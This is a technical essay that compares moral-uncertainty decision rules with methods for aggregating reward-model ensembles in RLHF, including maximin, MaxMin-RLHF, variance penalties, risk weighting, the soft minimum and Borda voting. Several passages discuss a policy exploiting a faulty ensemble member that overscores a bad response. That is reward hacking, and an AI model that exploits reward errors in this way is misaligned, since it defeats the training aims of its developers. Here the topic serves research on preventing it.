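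This violates dominance, which an ordinary average with fixed positive weights never does. Szabo and Modgil prove that their way of adjusting credences has this problem in general, and they defend it as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. That defence is hard to accept for reward models. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the averages become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot now chooses the left room. Reward models trained on comparisons have the same kind of arbitrary constant for each prompt. An engineer can safely let the weights of an ensemble change from one prompt to the next, as long as they are the same for every response to a given prompt.

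## Guarding against the worst case

Maximin selects the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest, so an enormous benefit on one theory can't decide the outcome. In the case of Susan and the medicine, A and C each score −100 on one theory, while B never scores below −1, so maximin selects B. Maximin doesn't use credences, so the answer is the same whether Susan is evenly split or nearly certain about chimpanzees, or has no idea.

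Maximin can also produce ties. Alice's bed nets and her dinner both have a lowest score of 0, so they rank equally. The political philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, favoured breaking ties between societies by comparing the second-worst-off person in each. Under the same tie-break, Alice would buy the nets, because their other score is 10 and the dinner's is 1.

### Choosing without credences

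MacAskill and colleagues draw an analogy for matching rules to the information available. They mention the view that someone should maximize expected value when they can assign probabilities, and use maximin when they have no clue.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He thought maximin was reasonable there because the choosers can't estimate probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes. Moon (2018) discusses these three features in *Value Incommensurability and Practical Reason*. Maximin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty, while Rawls's *difference principle* judges institutions by how the worst-off people fare. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*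 distinguishes the two, and engineers have versions of both.

Moon argues more generally that giving up a sure thing needs a justification. The usual one is expected value, which requires probabilities. Without them, nothing justifies gambling, so maximin is the default. Suppose the three models in the running example are moral theories. Option C guarantees a score of 5, and anyone who picks A instead gives up that guarantee for a score that may be 12 or 0. Moon is writing about alternatives that are hard to compare, such as an appetiser and a dessert, so applying the argument to moral theories is an inference.

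Maximin also needs only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. But it has to rank scores from different theories against each other, so it requires level comparability, which averaging does not.

### Objections to maximin

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago, but taking the Chicago job means catching a plane. The worst outcome of accepting it is dying in a crash, so maximin requires the tedious job. The rule would also forbid crossing a street. Harsanyi argues that maximin violates a continuity requirement, because the worst possibility determines the choice however small its probability.

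Moral uncertainty makes this problem with maximin worse. A theory with a credence of 0.00001 can determine the choice under maximin just by giving the lowest scores, whereas under averaging it would need enormous stakes. Suppose one theory scores every option between −1,000 and −990, while the others use a range from 0 to 100. Maximin will always pick the option that the first theory ranks highest, even if that option is 10 points better than the alternative on that theory and 100 points worse on all the others.

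Maximin also does not avoid credences entirely. Somebody could invent a theory on which eating rice is the gravest possible wrong, and another on which not eating rice is. A decision-maker has to exclude such theories, presumably because they are so implausible. But anyone who can judge that has at least rough credences, which maximin does not use when comparing options under the remaining theories.

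Moon considers a sharper counterexample. One option scores 0 or n, and the other scores 1/n or 1. If n is a million, maximin gives up a chance at a million to secure a millionth. Moon replies that the example works only if the gaps between scores mean something. If only the order of the scores matters, one could replace the million with 1.1 without changing anything, and the choice no longer looks absurd. That reply seems right for theories that only rank options, but it doesn't answer the counterexample for theories that also measure how much better one option is than another. It doesn't answer it for reward models either, since the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a judge's choice from the gap between two scores.

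Harsanyi adds that maximin gives reasonable advice only when expected utility would give much the same advice. Susan's case fits this, since averaging also selects B. A person with even rough credences therefore has little reason to use maximin. An engineer whose reward models differ only in their random seeds has more reason to use it, because there are no informative credences to discard.

### The lowest score in an ensemble

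Coste and colleagues justify using the minimum rule on an ensemble by pointing out that the reward for a response is too high only if every member overestimates it. One member that doesn't is enough to prevent this, and it can be a different member for each response. In the earlier example, where a faulty model scored an exploit at 1,000, the minimum rule gives the exploit a reward of 2 and the sound answer a reward of 8, and the engineer doesn't need to know which model is faulty. Coste and colleagues also like that the rule has no parameters to tune, though they warn that such conservative estimates can reduce performance somewhat.

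The protection from taking the minimum depends on how the members' errors are related. If five members make independent errors, each equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all five overestimate a given response is 1 in 32. Best-of-n with n = 12,500 would still include about 390 such responses, although the minimum would inflate each one's reward only by the smallest of its five errors. Taking the minimum protects much less if the members share their errors.

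The effect on a trained policy is easy to derive. Let πᵢ again be the ideal policy for model i alone and Zᵢ(x) its normalising constant. Putting the minimum reward into the same formula as before gives

π\* ∝ π₀ · exp( minᵢ Rᵢ / β ) = minᵢ [ π₀ · exp(Rᵢ/β) ] = minᵢ Zᵢπᵢ.

For each response, the minimum rule takes the lowest probability among the members' policies, after scaling, whereas the mean rule took a geometric mean. A low score from one model therefore becomes a complete veto instead of a partial one. In the earlier example, one model scored response P at −12, and the mean-reward policy produced P 12% or 88% of the time, depending on how highly the other two models scored it. Under the minimum rule, the policy produces P about six times in a million in both cases.

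*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* introduces PEPO, which builds such a policy without training reward models. It trains several policies on separate parts of the preference data, then makes each response's probability proportional to the lowest probability any of them assigns it, after a correction for each prompt. To answer a prompt, PEPO draws candidates from one policy and accepts or rejects them, which takes longer when the policies have few likely answers in common. Coste and colleagues instead trained every member of their ensemble on all the data, because members trained on less data performed worse.

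### When one member is too harsh

The gloomy moral theory has a counterpart in reward modelling. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that if one reward model scores every response at or below all the others, a policy trained to maximise the lowest score will depend largely on that model.

In the running example, subtracting 20 from all of model 1's scores leaves its preferences unchanged but makes its scores the lowest for all three responses (A −8, B −16 and C −15). The minimum rule therefore returns A, the response model 1 scores highest, although model 3 gives A a score of 0 and C a score of 11. The subtraction doesn't change the mean rule's ranking.

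A broken member can do more damage. If it returned −50 for everything, all responses would tie and the policy would have nothing to learn from. If it returned very low scores at random, the policy would learn the noise. Coste and colleagues' condition could still hold in both cases, because a member whose scores are always far too low never overestimates. The condition protects against overestimation but doesn't ensure that responses are ranked well.

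Engineers can reduce the problem by normalising the scores. Wang and colleagues subtract a separate constant for each prompt from each model's scores, which removes a uniform shift like the one above. This does not correct a model that is wrong about particular responses.

### The lowest score of a response and of a policy

A second engineering rule also goes by the name of max-min. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give each group of people a reward model and look for the policy that maximises

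minᵤ E[ Rᵤ(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where Rᵤ is the reward model for group u. The minimum rule finds the lowest score for each response and then averages over responses. MaxMin-RLHF averages each model's scores over the policy's responses, and over prompts, and then finds the lowest average.

Ignoring the KL penalty, the two rules give different answers in the running example.

| Policy | Model 1 average | Model 2 average | Model 3 average | Lowest average (MaxMin-RLHF) | Average of the lowest scores (minimum rule) |
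|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | 5 | 5 | 11 | 5 | **5** |
| A with probability 1/3, C with 2/3 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 7.33 | **7.33** | 3.33 |

The minimum rule always returns C, which no model scores below 5. MaxMin-RLHF selects the mixture, which has an expected score of 7.33 under every model. Adding more A to the mixture would lower the expected score under model 3, and adding more C would lower it under the other two models.

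The mixture's higher number comes with a weaker guarantee, because a third of its responses are A, which model 3 scores at 0. That may be fine if the models stand for groups of users with different tastes who will each use the system hundreds of times. But if model 3 is the only one that recognises a dangerous answer, a policy that gives that answer a third of the time offers little protection. MacAskill and colleagues let the options in a moral decision be either single acts or whole plans of action, so both rules count as maximin, one applied to single responses and the other to whole policies.

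The difference also matters when a model is faulty. Suppose the faulty model in the exploit example scores the sound answer 5 instead of 8. The minimum rule still ranks the sound answer higher, by 5 to 2. A MaxMin-RLHF policy would produce the exploit about three times in a thousand. Because the faulty model scores the exploit 1,000, producing it that often raises that model's average from 5 to almost 8 and barely lowers the other models' averages.

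Researchers face the same choice when they evaluate a trained model. *APPA* (2026), which trains on the preferences of several groups, averages each group's alignment score over all the test questions and then reports the lowest average. A group's score could be very low on one question without changing that figure much.

Wang and colleagues show that the max-min policy, the one with the best worst case, is also the best policy for a weighted average if the weights are the least favourable ones, as if an opponent had chosen the decision-maker's credences. In the running example, these weights are 7/18 for model 3 and a combined 11/18 for the other two. Both A and C then average 7.33, and under any other weights some response would score higher. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy is a weighted geometric mean of the members' separate policies, as it was for the mean rule, but with the least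 favourable weights.

### What pooling does to a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with what they call an impossibility result about ordinary RLHF, where an engineer pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward model. With enough data, that model learns an average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data.

Pooling resembles the mean rule, but it averages probabilities instead of scores. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the first response by 3 points and 20% prefer the second by 3. Averaging the scores gives the first response a lead of 1.8. Pooling gives it a 77% chance of winning a comparison, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.2. If the minority instead prefers the second response by 100 points, the average favours that response by 17.6, while the pooled model still puts the first ahead by about 1.2. Pooling is therefore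 immune to fanaticism, but a minority can't register how strongly it feels.

For a group with share η, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the parameters of the pooled reward model differ from those of the group's own by at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D,

where D limits the size of the features that the reward model uses. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. A second bound carries this over to the trained policy, whose shortfall, compared with a policy made for that group alone, also has a minimum that grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

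The name slightly overstates the result. When groups want different things, any single policy, including one from MaxMin-RLHF, will serve some group less well than its own policy could have. The theorem shows that pooling disadvantages distinctive minorities, but not how much another rule would reduce that disadvantage. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) makes the related argument that the disadvantage enters when engineers construct the training objective, so fixes after deployment treat only its symptoms.

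### How MaxMin-RLHF performed

The method must first infer the groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable. It then retrains each model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. At each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

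Chakraborty and colleagues first tried MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small model that was already old by 2024. The task was to write film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% wanted positive sentiment and 20% wanted brevity. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short.

In a larger experiment with Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following written descriptions of two groups' preferences. Within four rounds, the method had sorted every simulated user into the right group. A single reward model did much worse for the minority as the minority's share shrank. With equal groups, it predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When the majority was ten times larger, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The trained policies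 then answered 50 prompts, and GPT-4 judged how often each group would prefer their answers to the original model's.

| Training method | Dataset 1, group A / B | Dataset 2, group A / B | Dataset 3, group A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, A outnumbers B ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

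Chakraborty and colleagues emphasise the minority's gain of 10 to 15 points in the last comparison. But they describe learning MaxMin-RLHF's two reward models from an even split of users, so the fairer comparison is probably with the middle row. There the advantage for group B is 8 points on one dataset and 2 or 3 on the others, which isn't much on 50 prompts.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) supports this caution, reporting that MaxMin-RLHF serves a minority worse as its share of the data falls. MaxMin-RLHF gives priority to the worst-off group but has to estimate what that group wants from very few comparisons. SharedRep-RLHF therefore learns features that the groups have in common, so that the majority's data can improve the minority's reward model. Wang and colleagues focus instead on reducing computation. They combine policies already trained for single objectives and search only for the weights,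 and they report results comparable to or better than MaxMin-RLHF's.

### Between the average and the minimum

Harsanyi objected to giving the worst-off absolute priority, and better estimates wouldn't answer his objection. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under Rawls's difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug because they are worse off, even though the healthy patient would gain far more. MaxMin-RLHF gives the same priority to the group with the lowest expected reward. Raising that group's reward by 0.01 improves the objective even if every other group loses 5 points, as long as none of them ends up below it.

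Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a family of rules that allows less extreme priorities. The *power mean* of a set of non-negative scores is

M_p = ( Σ wᵢ Rᵢᵖ )^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. With equal weights, the running example gives these values. The column for 0 shows the limit as p approaches 0, which is the geometric mean.

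| Response | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | p → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **8** | 5.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 7 | **6.74** | **6.50** | **6.11** | **5** |

C overtakes A once p falls below about 0.72, so even mild caution changes the choice here. The formula needs non-negative scores, and adding a constant to one model's scores can change the ranking. The soft minimum also approaches the minimum as a limit, but it accepts negative scores.

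The power mean can apply either to each response's scores, as the minimum rule does, or to the policy's expected rewards, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Xiong and Singh apply it to expected rewards, and show that their target corresponds to MaxMin-RLHF's when the exponent is minus infinity. They treat a policy's expected rewards as a point in space, with one dimension per objective, and define a target region where the power mean is high enough. Each round of their algorithm moves the point towards this region by optimising an ordinary weighted average of the objectives, with weights that depend on the direction from the point to the region. Because each round uses only a weighted average, they can reuse the geometric-mean formula to combine existing policies with almost no new training.

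*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that MaxMin-RLHF and several alternatives make the aggregation rule more explicit, but notes that some of this work is not yet settled practice. The power mean also requires an explicit choice of p, and using the minimum rule amounts to choosing the most cautious value.

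## Penalising disagreement

The variance penalty sets a response's reward to the mean of the ensemble's scores minus λ times their variance, so a response loses reward when the members disagree about it. Coste and colleagues use it to stop a policy from exploiting a single faulty member that scores bad responses too highly. In the earlier example, where one faulty model scored an exploit at 1,000, the scores have a variance of about 9,860, so with λ = 0.5 the exploit's reward falls from 11.98 to about −4,918.

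Applied to moral theories, the same formula would count disagreement about an option against it. An option with middling support from every theory could then beat one with higher average support. Philosophers have offered several reasons for caution of this kind, but most of those reasons lead to a different formula.

### Hedging and risk aversion

*Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) describes advocates of *moral hedging* as holding that an agent should weigh the reasons given by every theory she finds at all credible, by how likely the theory is and how strong the reasons are. On that definition, maximising expected choiceworthiness is already hedging. Susan hedges when she picks the treatment that is slightly wrong on both of her theories, and the plain average is enough to select it.

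A variance penalty can favour an option with a lower average score if the theories disagree less about it. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and one option scores 10 under the first theory and 0 under the second, while another option scores 4 under both. The averages are 5 and 4. Someone who prefers the option with the average of 4 is *risk-averse* about which theory is true, because they accept a lower average in return for less spread.

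Penalising disagreement is different from risk aversion within a moral theory. Imagine a choice between saving four people for certain and a coin flip that saves ten or nobody. The flip might score 5 and the certain rescue 4 under a risk-neutral theory, but 2.5 and 4 under a risk-averse one. If we give the two theories equal credence, the flip averages 3.75 and the certain rescue 4, so a plain average leads to the cautious choice without any penalty for disagreement.

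*Against Moral Hedging* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) presents a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a larger family of rules, and attributes the problem to the assumption that moral value can be compared across theories. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the counterexample depends on a principle called Standard Dominance, which no one should find plausible if they take moral uncertainty seriously and don't know how risk-averse morality requires them to be. Even if this reply succeeds, moral value may still not be comparable across theories. That would be as much a problem for a variance penalty as for an average, since neither can be computed from scores that have no common scale.

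People can also be risk-averse for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup than a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory easily describes the first drinker, for whom extra coffee has diminishing value, whereas the second drinker cares about the gamble as a whole.

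To describe people like the second drinker, the economist Maurice Allais proposed in 1953 that a gamble's value is its expected utility plus a term for its riskiness, which depends on the standard deviation and on how lopsided the outcomes are. Riskiness is then bad in itself, which makes this proposal the closest philosophical match for the variance penalty. But it fits moral theories awkwardly, because a theory's score for an option is supposed to reflect every reason for or against that option, and few theories would count other theories' disagreement as a reason.

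### When a higher score lowers the total

The variance penalty also violates dominance. In the running example, every model scores response C (5, 5 and 11) higher than response B (4, 4 and 4), but B has the higher penalised reward, by 4 to 3.

The cause is easiest to see by asking what happens when one model's score rises slightly. With k equally weighted models and a mean score of μ, the penalised reward U changes at the rate

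∂U/∂Rⱼ = (1/k) · [ 1 − 2λ(Rⱼ − μ) ].

The 1 in the brackets comes from the rise in the mean, and the other term comes from the change in the variance. The rate is negative whenever Rⱼ exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), which is 1 point when λ = 0.5. Model 3's score for C is 4 points above the mean, so lowering that score would raise C's reward. With the other two scores fixed at 5, C's reward peaks at 5.25, when the third score is 6.5. If the third score is above about 9.85, C's reward is lower than B's.

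Economists have long known about this problem, because investors use the same formula to trade average returns against risk. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, derive the same threshold and show how strange the results can be. In one example, an investor can borrow to buy a risky asset with five possible returns. When the best return rises from 5% to 200% and the others stay the same, the investor who penalises variance cuts the holding from 2.08 times their wealth to 0.06 times.

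Maccheroni and colleagues fix this by lowering the highest payoffs until none exceeds the new mean by more than the threshold, and then applying the usual formula. In the running example, this caps C's third score at 6.5, which gives C a reward of 5.25. It caps both of A's scores of 12 at 3, which gives A a reward of 1. B's reward stays at 4, so C now ranks first. They prove that no other rule stays closer to the original formula while always respecting dominance and agreeing with the formula wherever it was already sound.

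The standard deviation is in the same units as the scores, so subtracting it doesn't make the ranking depend on their scale. The variance is in squared units, so dividing every score in the running example by 10 changes the penalised order from B, C, A to C, A, B. But subtracting either one can rank a response below another that every model scores lower. Scores of 4.1, 4.1 and 10.1 have a mean of 6.1 and a standard deviation of about 2.83, which leaves a reward of about 3.27, while scores of 4, 4 and 4 have a reward of 4.

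If the penalty is c standard deviations, an engineer can prevent this by choosing a small enough c. A similar calculation shows that the penalty has this problem only when a score is more than 1/c standard deviations above the mean. Among k equally weighted models, no score can be more than √(k − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so the penalty is safe if c is at most 1/√(k − 1), which is about 0.71 for three models and 0.5 for five. The variance penalty has no such safe value of λ unless something limits how far apart the scores can be.

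### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, has a way to be cautious without this problem. Ordinary expected utility is the lowest value a gamble might yield, plus each possible improvement on it multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak lets people give these improvements less weight. Applied to moral theories, with an option's scores in order from x₁, the lowest, to xₙ, the highest, the *risk-weighted* value is

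x₁ + Σ r(pᵢ) · (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 2 to n,

where pᵢ is the total credence in the theories with scores xᵢ to xₙ. The risk function r never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is the plain average. If r(p) = p², a coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth $25 to someone who values every dollar equally.

With squared probabilities, response A is worth 0 + (2/3)² × 12 = 5.33, B is worth 4, and C is worth 5 + (1/3)² × 6 = 5.67, so C ranks first. The rule respects dominance because raising a score can only enlarge an improvement or make it more probable. A response's value always lies between its lowest and highest scores.

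If someone draws two models at random, allowing the same model twice, the chance that both score a response at or above a given level is p². Squaring the probabilities therefore makes the risk-weighted value equal to the expected value of the lower of the two scores. This is also the mean minus half the average gap between the two scores, so the rule penalises disagreement, but raising a model's score never lowers the response's value. Cubing the probabilities gives the expected value of the lowest of three draws, and as the number of draws grows, the result approaches that of the minimum rule.

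Maximin is the extreme case, in which r is 0 for every probability below 1. Easwaran adapts Buchak's rule by allowing an infinite range of weights. The adapted rule can include maximin preferences and still satisfy stochastic dominance, the principle that making good outcomes more probable improves a gamble.

Buchak's main argument for the rule is that reasonable people have preferences that expected utility theory can't represent. In Allais's puzzle, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If u is utility, the first preference requires 0.1·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0) to be greater than 0.11·u($1m), and the second requires it to be smaller. But if $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million, the risk-weighted rule with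 squared probabilities yields both preferences.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely discussed objection is that such rules make people inconsistent over time. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, and 89 of them pay $1 million whatever the agent does. With any other ticket, she can take $1 million or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, the squared rule favours a plan to take the certain million. Once she learns that she holds one of the other 11 tickets, the gamble is worth 1.65 times the certain million under the same rule, and she abandons the plan. This is a serious objection to a rule that people live by, but it matters less for an ensemble that scores a finished response once.

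MacAskill and colleagues are open to risk weighting, but they also note an argument for the risk-neutral version. The philosopher Martin Peterson derived expected utility from principles that require a measure of how good outcomes are before anyone considers gambles. Critics usually see that requirement as a weakness, but it causes less trouble under moral uncertainty because each theory's choiceworthiness scores already provide the measure.

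Risk weighting also requires more comparability than averaging does. If Alice cubes the probabilities, the bed nets are worth 0.3³ × 10 = 0.27 and the dinner 0.7³ × 1 = 0.34, so she goes out to eat. Subtracting 10 from both of the demanding theory's scores doesn't change how it ranks the options, but the nets then score 0 on both theories and the dinner is worth about −6.2, so Alice buys the nets. The plain average favours the nets by 2.3 in both versions. A risk-averse Alice therefore needs level comparability, because she has to know whether dinner is a missed opportunity or a wrong under the demanding theory.

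Squaring reduces fanaticism about enormous benefits but increases it about enormous wrongs. In Baker's example, squaring reduces the fanatical theory's credence from 0.00001 to one in ten billion, so its preferred option is worth barely more than 5, and the moderate theory's choice wins with nearly 10. But when an improbable theory gives an option its lowest score, squaring roughly doubles that theory's weight.

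### The soft minimum

Hahami and colleagues derive caution from a contest with an imaginary adversary. The ensemble's scores for one response start with weights wᵢ, which are normally equal. The adversary may choose other weights qᵢ to make the average as low as possible, but pays a cost for departing from the original ones. Writing τ for the price of departing, the response's reward is

min over q of { Σ qᵢRᵢ + τ · Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/wᵢ) }.

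The second sum is the KL divergence between the new weights and the old. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the weights summing to 1, shows that the adversary's best choice is to make qᵢ proportional to wᵢ · exp(−Rᵢ/τ), which moves weight towards the low scores. Putting those weights back into the expression cancels the terms in qᵢRᵢ and leaves

soft minimum = −τ · log Σ wᵢ · exp(−Rᵢ/τ).

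When τ is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the weights, and the result is the mean. As τ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score with almost no penalty, and the result is the minimum. The soft minimum always respects dominance, because raising any Rᵢ makes the sum smaller and the reward larger.

At τ = 1, the adversary for response A moves nearly all the weight to model 3. The penalty for this shift is log 3, or 1.10, which is also A's reward because model 3 scores A at 0. For C, the adversary moves almost all of model 3's weight to the two models that score C at 5, giving a reward of 5.40. B stays at 4 whatever the weights.

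This contest produces the variance penalty when the possible rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The adversary does best by shifting the whole distribution down by σ²/τ, for which it incurs a penalty of σ²/(2τ). Adding that penalty to the lowered mean gives a reward of μ − σ²/(2τ). This is a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ), so the usual λ = 0.5 corresponds to τ = 1. For other distributions, the formula is an approximation that works well only when τ is large.

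| τ | λ = 1/(2τ) | A, soft minimum | A, variance penalty | C, soft minimum | C, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | → 0 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 6.27 | 6.40 | 6.63 | 6.60 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 3.19 | 2.67 | 6.02 | 5.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | −8 | 5.40 | 3 |
| → 0 | → ∞ | 0 | → −∞ | 5 | → −∞ |

At τ = 1, the variance penalty puts A and C below every score that any model gave them. A bell curve has no lower limit, so the adversary can shift it down as far as the budget allows. For C, the adversary moves the mean from 7 to −1, and adding the penalty of 4 for that shift brings the reward to 3. In the exact version, the adversary can only reweight the existing scores, and C's lowest score is 5. Hahami and colleagues say that no distribution over the ensemble's own scores can justify a reward below the lowest of them.

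They nevertheless recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%, and finer details of the distribution are harder still to estimate. For reward models, this choice has a reasonable defence. If five scores are a small sample from a wide range of plausible rewards, the true reward could easily be lower than all five, and one surprisingly high score may be a sign that the range is wide. The defence depends on how well an ensemble's variance tracks its real error. It doesn't carry over to moral theories, because an agent's credences already cover every theory she is considering, and she hasn't drawn those theories from a wider population.

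The soft minimum differs philosophically from Buchak's rule. It ranks options exactly as expected utility theory would if a score of R had a utility of −exp(−R/τ). This curve flattens as R rises, so each extra point adds less utility, just as a second cup is worth less than the first to the coffee drinker who can't tolerate it. This is hard to defend for choiceworthiness, which is already supposed to measure the strength of reasons, so it is unclear why strong reasons should be discounted. It makes more sense for reward models, because very high scores are often errors.

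The soft minimum also gives every member a partial veto, because it can never exceed a member's score by more than τ · log(1/wᵢ). With τ = 1, that margin is 1.1 for one of three equally weighted models and 4.6 for a model with a weight of 0.01. Even a theory with a credence of 0.00001 has a margin of only 11.5, so if it scores an option at −1,000, the option's overall value can't be above −988. Like Buchak's rule, the soft minimum limits the effect of enormous positive scores but not of enormous negative ones. Under the soft minimum, the effect of an enormous negative score barely depends on the theory's credence.

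### How much caution

Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's parameter τ equal to β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, which leaves engineers one less parameter to tune. They say they do this for simplicity and that the two need not be equal. β controls how far the policy may move from the starting model, while τ reflects how much the engineer distrusts the ensemble. An engineer could have an excellent ensemble and still want the policy to stay close to the starting model.

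Tying λ and τ to the KL coefficient β can also produce extreme values. Coste and colleagues trained some policies with β = 0.01, which would imply λ = 50 and τ = 0.01. At that τ, the soft minimum would be almost identical to the minimum rule. Best-of-n has no KL coefficient, so an engineer who uses it has to choose τ some other way.

When the two are equal, the ideal policy has a neat form, which follows from the formula used for the mean and minimum rules. With πᵢ and Zᵢ as before,

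π\* ∝ π₀ / Σ wᵢ · exp(−Rᵢ/β) = 1 / Σ [ wᵢ / (Zᵢπᵢ) ].

This is a weighted harmonic mean of the members' policies, after scaling. It is stricter than the geometric mean that the mean rule produces and milder than the minimum. With τ = β = 1, it would produce response P from the earlier example about 18 times in a million, compared with 12% of the time under the mean rule and six times in a million under the minimum rule.

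The preference for agreement comes from the adversary, not from uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues also consider an agent with no adversary, who treats a high reward as evidence that a response is optimal and averages over the possible rewards by Bayes' rule. The resulting formula, β · log Σ wᵢ · exp(Rᵢ/β), has the opposite signs and raises the reward of responses that the models disagree about. With β = 1, response A would get 11.59 and C 9.91. An engineer has reason to imagine an adversary because training searches for responses whose scores are too high.

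*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) gives the adversary less freedom. It uses a single reward model, whose last layer computes a score as a weighted sum of features, and estimates a region that probably contains the correct weights. The adversary picks the worst weights in that region, but must use the same ones for every response. The paper proves that this is less conservative than penalising each response separately, because separate penalties can assume different worst-case weights for each response.

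In the running example, the mixture of A and C that MaxMin-RLHF selects has an expected score of 7.33 under every model, so a variance penalty on its expected scores would subtract nothing. Penalising each response instead would reduce the mixture's average reward to −0.67.

Zhang and colleagues also subtract the score that the adversary's weights give to a reference response, such as a good answer written by a person, so the adversary gains nothing by lowering every score equally.

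## Voting among theories and reward models

Averaging, maximin and the penalties for disagreement all work on scores, but some moral theories don't provide any. For Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask which of those two gaps is larger. Other theories do measure such gaps, but there is no obvious way to convert one theory's units into another's. James Hudson concluded from this that hedging between such theories was impossible, and Edward Gracely concluded that a person should just follow the theory most likely to be right.

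MacAskill and colleagues point out that elections work with equally little information, since a count can produce a winner from ballots that rank the candidates without recording how much the voter prefers one to the next. They therefore treat theories as voters, options as candidates, and the credence in a theory as its share of the votes.

### Points for rank

Julia, a judge, is very confident that a man accused of murder is innocent. A crowd outside will riot if she acquits him, and several people will die. He would be acquitted at a later retrial, with much less risk of a riot.

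| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| Deontology | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both select conviction. Yet the retrial ranks first or second under every theory, and conviction ranks last under theories with a combined credence of 65%.

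The *Borda rule* uses each theory's whole ranking. On each theory, an option scores the number of options below it minus the number above it. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in that theory and adds the results. When there are no ties, counting only the options below gives the same order. Scored this way, the retrial gets 0.35 × 1 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.31 × 1 = 1.34, acquittal gets 0.96, and conviction gets 0.70.

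Voting theorists often prefer rules that elect any candidate who would beat each rival head to head. MacAskill and colleagues reject these rules because becoming more confident in a theory can make the outcome worse by that theory's own ranking. In their example, a military commander has four options and spreads her credence over five theories. One head-to-head rule selects arming her soldiers more heavily. If she raises her credence in one theory from 1/16 to 1/4, the rule instead selects bombing an ammunition factory, which that theory ranks lower. Hervé Moulin proved that every rule of this type has the same fault. The Borda rule doesn't have it. In an ensemble that used a head-to-head rule, adding a second copy of a reward model could replace the winning response with one that the model scores lower.

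### Near-copies

In the running example, models 1 and 2 rank the responses A, C, B, and model 3 ranks them C, B, A. If a response gets one point from each model for every response ranked below it, A and C tie. Suppose the language model also samples a slightly worse version of B, which every reward model scores at 3.9.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Points | Points with the near-copy |
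|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | **4** | 6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | **4** | **7** |
| Near-copy of B | – | – | – | – | 1 |

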